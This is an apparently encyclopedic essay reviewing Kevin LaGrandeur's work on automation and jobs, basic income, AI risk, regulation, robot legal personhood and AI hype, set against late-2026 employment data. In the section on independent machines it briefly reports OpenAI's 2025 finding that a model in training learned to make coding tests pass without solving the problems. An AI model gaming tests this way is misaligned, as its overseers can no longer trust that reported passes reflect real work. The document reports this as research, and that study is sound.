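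Under an idea from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, internet companies would pay small fees for the data and digital work they now use for free, and the money would go to the public as "micro-incomes". Google, for example, trained its translation software on millions of human translations and never paid the translators. The editors cite as a precedent Alaska, which sends its residents a yearly check from oil revenue. That is a good precedent for an equal dividend from a shared resource, but not for crediting each person for their own data, which would pay the most to people whose data was worth most, and they might not be the people who had lost their jobs. The editors don't estimate how much the fees would raise, so it's unclear whether the fees could cover much of a basic income.

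The introduction adds a fourth proposal, to use some of the fees to subsidize cheap technology for poor regions and for displaced workers who need to retrain.

### Badges, basic income and simulated brains

The contributors take very different positions, and their views are not necessarily LaGrandeur's. Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, makes a moral argument for it. He says that everyone in an economy contributes to what it produces and that the wealthy benefit greatly from this common stock, so everyone deserves a minimum income from it. He calls basic income "the abolition of enslavement once and for all". This claim connects the book, which LaGrandeur co-edited, to his *Artificial Slaves*, because it resembles the hopeful reading of Aristotle, in which machines free people from forced labor. Küsters and Schneider point out that automation might remove the need for slaves without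 freeing anyone.

Yvonne Stevens and Gary Marchant, who work on the law of emerging technology, propose rewarding people with digital badges for activities society considers meaningful, such as child care, volunteering or writing open-source software. People could trade the badges for goods and services beyond the necessities. This might preserve some of the purpose and recognition that people get from a job. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which activities count. Stevens and Marchant cite China's planned "social credit" database as a precedent, but it is more worrying than reassuring.

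The economist Robin Hanson imagines a world of "ems", exact computer simulations of particular human brains. Ems would outwork ordinary people, who could prosper only by becoming ems or by investing early in ems and their work. Hanson thought ems were more likely than human-level AI to arrive in the next century or so. That prediction looks much less plausible now than it did in 2017. But his point about investment doesn't depend on brain simulation, because who owns the machines matters a great deal if machines do most of the work.

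Claudio Gutierrez, a computer scientist at the University of Chile, thinks the book largely avoids that question. In his review for *Science & Technology Studies*, he strongly recommends the book but complains that, apart from a couple of authors, it treats capitalism and private ownership of machines "almost like nature". He asks what work would mean if the machines were common property. He also finds the book biased towards the United States and Europe, and says workers mostly appear in it as "others", as if automation were a problem only for people who live on wages.

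These criticisms fit the introduction fairly well. The editors want the public to share in the value of data, but they leave the machines privately owned. Poor countries appear mainly as places that need cheap laptops and wind-up radios. The charge about workers is a little harsh, since the editors write of "our replacement by machines". Still, they say much more about what governments should do for workers than about what workers might do for themselves.

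### New work for old

Economists usually reply that new work has always replaced the old. Companies adopt machines to lower their costs, which lets them charge less and sell more. If sales grow enough, even the industry that automates may employ more people. The economist James Bessen's well-known example is the bank teller. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and for many years employed more tellers overall.

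The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise say that the earlier upheavals caused hardship but that society recovered. They add that experts disagree about whether the current changes could be faster, broader or deeper.

LaGrandeur accepts most of this history, and his opinion piece also predicts more jobs in the end. He worries about the transition. James Clark, another contributor, points out in his chapter that the people who lose their jobs are not the same people who get the new ones. A weaver who lost his living to a power loom gained little from the office jobs of a later century. The history is therefore good evidence against predictions of permanent joblessness, but it does little to weaken the case for helping people through the change.

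Such worries are also old. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning about automation and jobs by 1950. That history is a reason to be cautious about claiming that this time is different, but it doesn't show that the effects of automation will never be different.

### The forecast and the figures for late 2026

Nearly ten years after LaGrandeur's warning, mass unemployment has not occurred. The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

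Low unemployment is compatible with a weak job market, however. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, and the average spell of unemployment reached 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021. The unemployment rate fell while 178,000 people left the labor force, and it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. Associated Press' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026) explains that tighter immigration policy and the retirement of baby boomers have left fewer people competing for jobs. Some economists think the country could now keep unemployment steady with almost no new jobs. Unemployment in 2026 is therefore low partly because there are fewer workers, and the rate can't show how many jobs AI has removed or prevented.

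Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*), so three and a half years of AI layoffs equal about an eighth of one ordinary month's total.

The count could be too low because it includes only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against taking such explanations at face value. The monthly numbers also vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted a record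 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

The job losses only partly match the predictions in the 2017 introduction. According to Goldman, AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. LaGrandeur and Hughes correctly predicted that automation would affect customer service and spread into office work. But they expected creative work to be safer, and Hughes's chapter listed designers among the occupations that might grow for a time. Construction, where they gave the example of a bricklaying robot, has benefited from AI. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the broader trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

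So far the damage shows up more in hiring than in layoffs, with employers doing little of either. Unemployment among young tech workers has risen above the rate for tech workers as a whole. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers in AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest.

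This pattern gives some support to LaGrandeur's choice of remedies. A basic income would reach both people who lose a job and graduates whom nobody hires, while unemployment insurance mostly helps the first group.

LaGrandeur could also argue that he was early rather than wrong. Goldman expects AI to displace more workers after 2027, and up to 9% of workers over the whole transition. It also expects the losses to speed up in a recession, as losses of routine jobs did in past downturns. Sceptics such as computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expect people to keep their jobs but spend more time checking and supervising machines. The 2026 figures can't settle this, because the economy has not yet been through a recession with AI this capable.

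Küsters and Schneider show that some economists apply the term "technological unemployment" to particular occupations and others only to the national rate, so the same data can confirm or refute the claim that it exists. A few occupations probably already have some by the first standard. But LaGrandeur warned of mass unemployment across the whole country, and he expected the danger in the short term. Because he called it only a possibility, its absence so far doesn't strictly refute him, but it does count against his sense of how soon the danger would come.

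## AI risk, regulation and hype

LaGrandeur wrote about the dangers of modern AI before his book on Renaissance androids came out, in the essay "The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave" (*Science Fiction Studies*, July 2011). The essay traces the master's mixed feelings about artificial servants, which the book also describes, from ancient Greece to the present. According to the journal's abstract (*Article Abstracts*, 2011), LaGrandeur finds the archetype of the rebellious servant in the theory behind real AI as well as in stories.

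### A search for mastery

In *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (2012), an extract that the IEET republished the following year, LaGrandeur presents modern AI as a search for mastery that may escape control. He quotes the scholar Timothy Lenoir, who wrote that Norbert Wiener and the other founders of cybernetics wanted "a position of mastery and control" in an unpredictable postwar world. LaGrandeur answers that both are "tenuous things". His evidence is a 2009 newspaper article about technologists who thought that connected computer networks might begin to organise and copy themselves, and eventually surpass people in intelligence. The technologists reacted with joy or paranoia, depending on how controllable they thought such networks would be.

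LaGrandeur suggests there may be so many pessimists because the military pays for so much of the leading research. Citing P. W. Singer, who writes about military robots, he says the US armed forces supplied most of the money for AI, were motivated by the wars in the Middle East, and already had a network of contractors to do the work. He concludes that a truly intelligent artificial servant would most likely come from efforts to develop automated weapons.

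That forecast has not held up, because weapons research did not produce the leading AI systems. GPT-3, the language model that prompted his next paper discussed here, came from OpenAI, which hoped to sell it to businesses for jobs like running customer-service chatbots. In *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024) note that industry has taken the lead in computing power, data and talent. They also describe governments treating AI as a strategic national asset, so the military interest is real.

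### GPT-3 and the fear of our own ingenuity

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI let invited testers try GPT-3, which could write essays, poems and computer code from a prompt as short as a single word. LaGrandeur (2020), in *How safe is our reliance on AI, and should we regulate it?*, was impressed by the writing but troubled by some of the results. When Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, gave a GPT-3 tweet generator words such as "Jews" and "women", it produced antisemitic and sexist tweets. LaGrandeur also worried about how much text such software could produce.

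LaGrandeur treats the reaction to GPT-3 as the latest case of an old fear. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates mentions statues by Daedalus that run away unless someone ties them down. Talos, the metal giant who guards Crete, burns ships with his heated body. In medieval legend, the talking head of Gerbert of Aurillac gives its owner bad information that leads to his death, and a terrified pupil smashes the automaton of Albertus Magnus. As in the book, he reads these stories as warnings about human ambition.

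LaGrandeur takes a more exact warning from Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener worried that machines would take people's jobs and that people would let machines make important decisions. He expected only the first problem to pass. He illustrated his warning with "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story about a father whose wish for money is granted exactly as worded, as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener argued that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", so they would accept a machine's decisions without asking what principles lay behind them.

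In a 1954 essay, the philosopher Martin Heidegger worried that technology was leading people to see the world as a "standing-reserve" of materials to measure and use. According to LaGrandeur, Heidegger thought people made this worse by trying to improve the technology instead of understanding it differently.

LaGrandeur concludes that the problem for both Wiener and Heidegger "is not really our machines, but ourselves". People fail to anticipate what their inventions will do, and they are too eager to hand over their work. This fits Wiener's view very well but Heidegger's less well, because Heidegger did not regard the technological outlook as a lapse in self-control that more care could correct. He would probably have seen ethics checklists and safety certificates as part of the same attempt to manage everything.

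The best example in LaGrandeur's paper of the hazards of delegating decisions to algorithms is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. US regulators found that one program had helped to set it off by selling at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. The program, which was not intelligent, did what its users had told it to do, and Wiener's story describes the same danger.

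### A sound warning or a habit of mind

LaGrandeur calls these fears "archetypal" and says they are embedded in the collective psyche. He also treats the stories as good advice, writing that they have "cautioned continually over the eons" against taking shortcuts with dangerous tools. These claims are in tension, because if people are disposed to fear artificial servants whatever the servants are like, the fear's recurrence is weak evidence that it is justified this time.

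LaGrandeur's own historical account makes the problem worse, because some of the warnings began as prejudice against people like Gerbert, who introduced Europe to Arabic numerals and built a clock and a church organ. He explains that medieval scholars attracted stories about demonic heads partly because ordinary people distrusted learning, and partly because the scholars used Arabic ideas when Europeans saw Arabs as enemies. He quotes William of Malmesbury, who admitted that common people often accused outstanding scholars of talking with the devil.

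In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, Bracanović (2026) gives a reason the fear might recur even without much danger. For our ancestors, failing to notice a hostile creature was usually far more harmful than a false alarm, so evolution favoured minds that detect intention too readily. Machines that move or talk trigger the same response. He adds that people turn emotional reactions into moral problems and pass on alarming news faster than reassuring news, and that academics can advance their careers by finding new dangers.

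This is a plausible account of why people worry about AI, but it cannot show that they are wrong to worry. Bracanović accepts that many of the concerns are sound and says that his case is circumstantial. Part of it is a count of academic publications, which found 3,268 on AI ethics and only 423 on world hunger. The difference may show that academics have odd priorities, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

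LaGrandeur would make a stronger case by explaining how AI can go wrong than by pointing out how old the fear of it is. Wiener's warning is more useful than the myth of Talos because it identifies a failure that anyone can check for, in which a system does what was literally asked but defeats the purpose of the request.

### Present harms and independent machines

LaGrandeur presents the case for catastrophe mainly by citing Elon Musk, who put the chance of making AI safe at 5–10%, and Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, who feared in 2000 that intelligent machines might replace the human species. He also quotes researchers who disagree, such as Miguel Nicolelis, an expert on connecting brains to machines, who called the idea that digital machines will one day surpass human capacity "total baloney".

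LaGrandeur sides with the researchers. He wants most of the effort to go into problems AI already causes, such as lost jobs, lost privacy and unfair hiring. He also claims that automated policing tools have led to the wrong person being imprisoned or even executed, but he cites only one news article as support.

Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, defend a similar position with more philosophical argument. They argue that only a whole person living among others sees or knows anything, so it is a mistake to say that a brain does. They conclude that no arrangement of matter modelled on a brain will be intelligent. In their view, AI is dangerous only through what people do with it, such as putting it in charge of an atomic bomb. They also think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now.

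The last point is a fair concern about priorities. The philosophical argument is much weaker, because a machine can do damage without understanding anything in a human sense, as the selling program of 2010 did. Safety depends on how well a system pursues a goal and whether people can stop it.

LaGrandeur wrote in 2020 that no human-level AI could act independently, and that none was likely to in the near future "or even in the far future". Six years later, AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can also do original research. By 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests its own programs, had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. Whether such systems are "human-level"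 is debatable, since people still choose most of the goals and the systems are better at some kinds of work than others, but AI can already act independently.

The same agents also complicate his claim that the fault lies with people, not machines. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model being trained on coding tasks had learned to make the tests pass without solving the problems. No user asked it to cheat, so careful use is not enough protection. But developers design the training that rewards such shortcuts, so LaGrandeur could fairly say that people are still responsible.

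### Regulation from the ground up

LaGrandeur wants regulation to start with the people closest to the technology. He puts consumers first because their demand for convenience leads companies to build machines that take over work and decisions. His examples include minor ones, such as letting a phone choose a route or a restaurant, and a deadly one, Tesla's Autopilot.

LaGrandeur also thinks inventors and their teams should consider the ethics of a project before they start, give it up if it is too risky, and keep monitoring whatever they release. His model is the geneticist George Church, who made an ethics expert a permanent member of his research team at Harvard.

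LaGrandeur recommends that a team draw its questions from a Harvard Berkman Klein Center comparison of 36 sets of AI principles. The comparison found eight common themes: privacy, fairness, human values, safety and security, transparent and explainable decisions, human control, accountability, and professional responsibility.

LaGrandeur calls the themes a consensus among developers, but this is too narrow because governments and campaign groups wrote many of the 36 documents. The list is a reasonable starting point, but it does not cover what a team should do when two themes conflict, such as when testing a system for racial bias requires collecting private data about race.

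Professional associations and companies come after individuals, and should reinforce good behaviour and catch what the inventors miss. LaGrandeur praises OpenAI for letting outsiders test GPT-3, and takes chief executive Sam Altman's polite reply to Pesenti as evidence that the company's concern was sincere. This is weak evidence, because a company can reply politely without being concerned, and the person who exposed the problem worked for another company. Westerstrand and colleagues point to a later report that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

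LaGrandeur calls government the "last resort" for regulating AI, because fewer of the people involved at that stage understand AI, and they can produce silly or harmful rules. But he also says that some outside regulation "will be necessary", since bad actors can so easily misuse facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos). He asks why AI could not have something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft.

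Both statements can be true if "last resort" means only that the law should cover whatever self-regulation leaves over. LaGrandeur seems to mean this, since he says that good self-regulation would reduce wasteful government regulation. But a last resort normally comes after everything else has failed, and waiting that long is a poor plan for his own examples. Someone who makes deepfakes for blackmail will not follow a list of eight themes. The aviation comparison also fits badly, because he proposes outside checks after a product's release, whereas the FAA certifies an airliner's design before it carries passengers. If AI is risky enough to need an agency like the FAA, government has to get involved before release.

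Events in the United States have not happened in the order he set out. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

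The government became involved before release, while companies were still working out how to govern themselves. This counts against LaGrandeur's sequence as a prediction, though he offered it as advice. He feared rules written by people who know too little about AI. The revocation points to another problem, which he did not discuss: rules that one president makes and the next cancels leave companies unsure what they have to do. An FAA for AI would probably need an act of Congress behind it, as the FAA has.

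### Legal personhood for robots

LaGrandeur's example of silly regulation is a 2017 EU report that, he says, recommended giving AI certain rights of legal personhood so that it could be liable for damage. He calls the idea ridiculous, asking how an AI could pay compensation and objecting that no existing AI could act independently. He adds that 156 experts on AI, ethics and law derided the proposal in a letter, but his footnote for the letter mistakenly cites the Harvard comparison.

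His account makes the proposal sound firmer than it was. At one point he calls it "EU legislation", but it was a resolution of the European Parliament, which cannot make EU law by itself. The resolution asked the European Commission to consider several ways to settle who pays when a robot causes harm. One was to create, in the long run, a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Others were compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which partly answer his question about how a robot could pay.

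LaGrandeur's objection about independence has lost its force now that agents act for hours without supervision. It was never quite the right objection, because legal personhood does not require a mind. A company is a legal person that can own property and lose a lawsuit without being intelligent. A better reason to reject legal personhood for robots is that a manufacturer could use a robot's legal status to escape responsibility for a bad product. That reason holds however capable AI becomes, and it is consistent with LaGrandeur's view that people should answer for what they build.

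### The consequences of AI hype

In 2023 LaGrandeur turned to a different danger, exaggerated claims about what AI can do. His short paper "The consequences of AI hype" appeared in *AI and Ethics* and became part of a collection of twenty pieces on the subject, where it directly follows the editors' introduction, *The ethical implications of AI hype* by Duarte, Barrow and colleagues (2024). In *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype*, Duarte (2024) describes an overview of the state and consequences of hype, with case studies on self-driving cars, law and the displacement of workers. She does not name its author, but it is almost certainly LaGrandeur's paper, because Markelius and colleagues cite him for the same three subjects.

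Hype can do harm in each of these areas even when the technology has only the faults that an honest description would have revealed. A driver who believes that a car drives itself may stop watching the road. In 2023 a judge sanctioned New York lawyers who had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Predictions about jobs can mislead people years before any machine is ready. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

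Later writers use LaGrandeur's paper mainly as a starting point. Markelius and colleagues take his three risks as known and turn to costs they think others overlook, such as the water and electricity that data centres consume. They also examine what drives hype, including the habit of describing software as if it had a mind. Their most worrying example is software that is supposed to judge a job applicant's personality from a 30-second video while ignoring what the applicant says. They compare such tools to a complicated random number generator. Bracanović cites LaGrandeur on hype among the general public, then argues that AI ethicists exaggerate too. That criticism could apply to LaGrandeur's archetypes, though hardly to his complaints about hiring software.

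These writers define hype differently. Duarte uses the word for exaggeration that misrepresents what AI can do. Markelius and colleagues define it as a worldwide fixation on AI, and leave open whether the technology deserves the attention. The difference matters in 2026 because AI has improved so fast that many claims that sounded exaggerated turned out to be too modest.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI progress in 2021 and reviewed them in *AI Forecasting* (2022). The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 12.7% by June 2022. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% that month.

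One test proves little by itself, but what agents can now do is further evidence of rapid progress. The complaint about hype therefore looks weak as a general warning about what AI would soon be able to do. Duarte saw signs in September 2024 that the bubble was deflating, but the technology kept improving quickly. LaGrandeur's three cases, however, concern particular products and the people who trust them, and a hiring tool can be worthless in the same year that another system does brilliant mathematics. Rapid progress may even make overselling easier, because buyers who have seen AI do astonishing things have little reason to doubt the next claim.

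In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could transform society as electricity did, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into useful products and getting people to adopt them. They want policy to concentrate on making society better able to withstand AI's harms. LaGrandeur has also emphasised human choices since at least 2020, but he combined this with a low estimate of what machines would ever do. His argument about human responsibility does not depend on that estimate, so he could adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's position with little change to his own.
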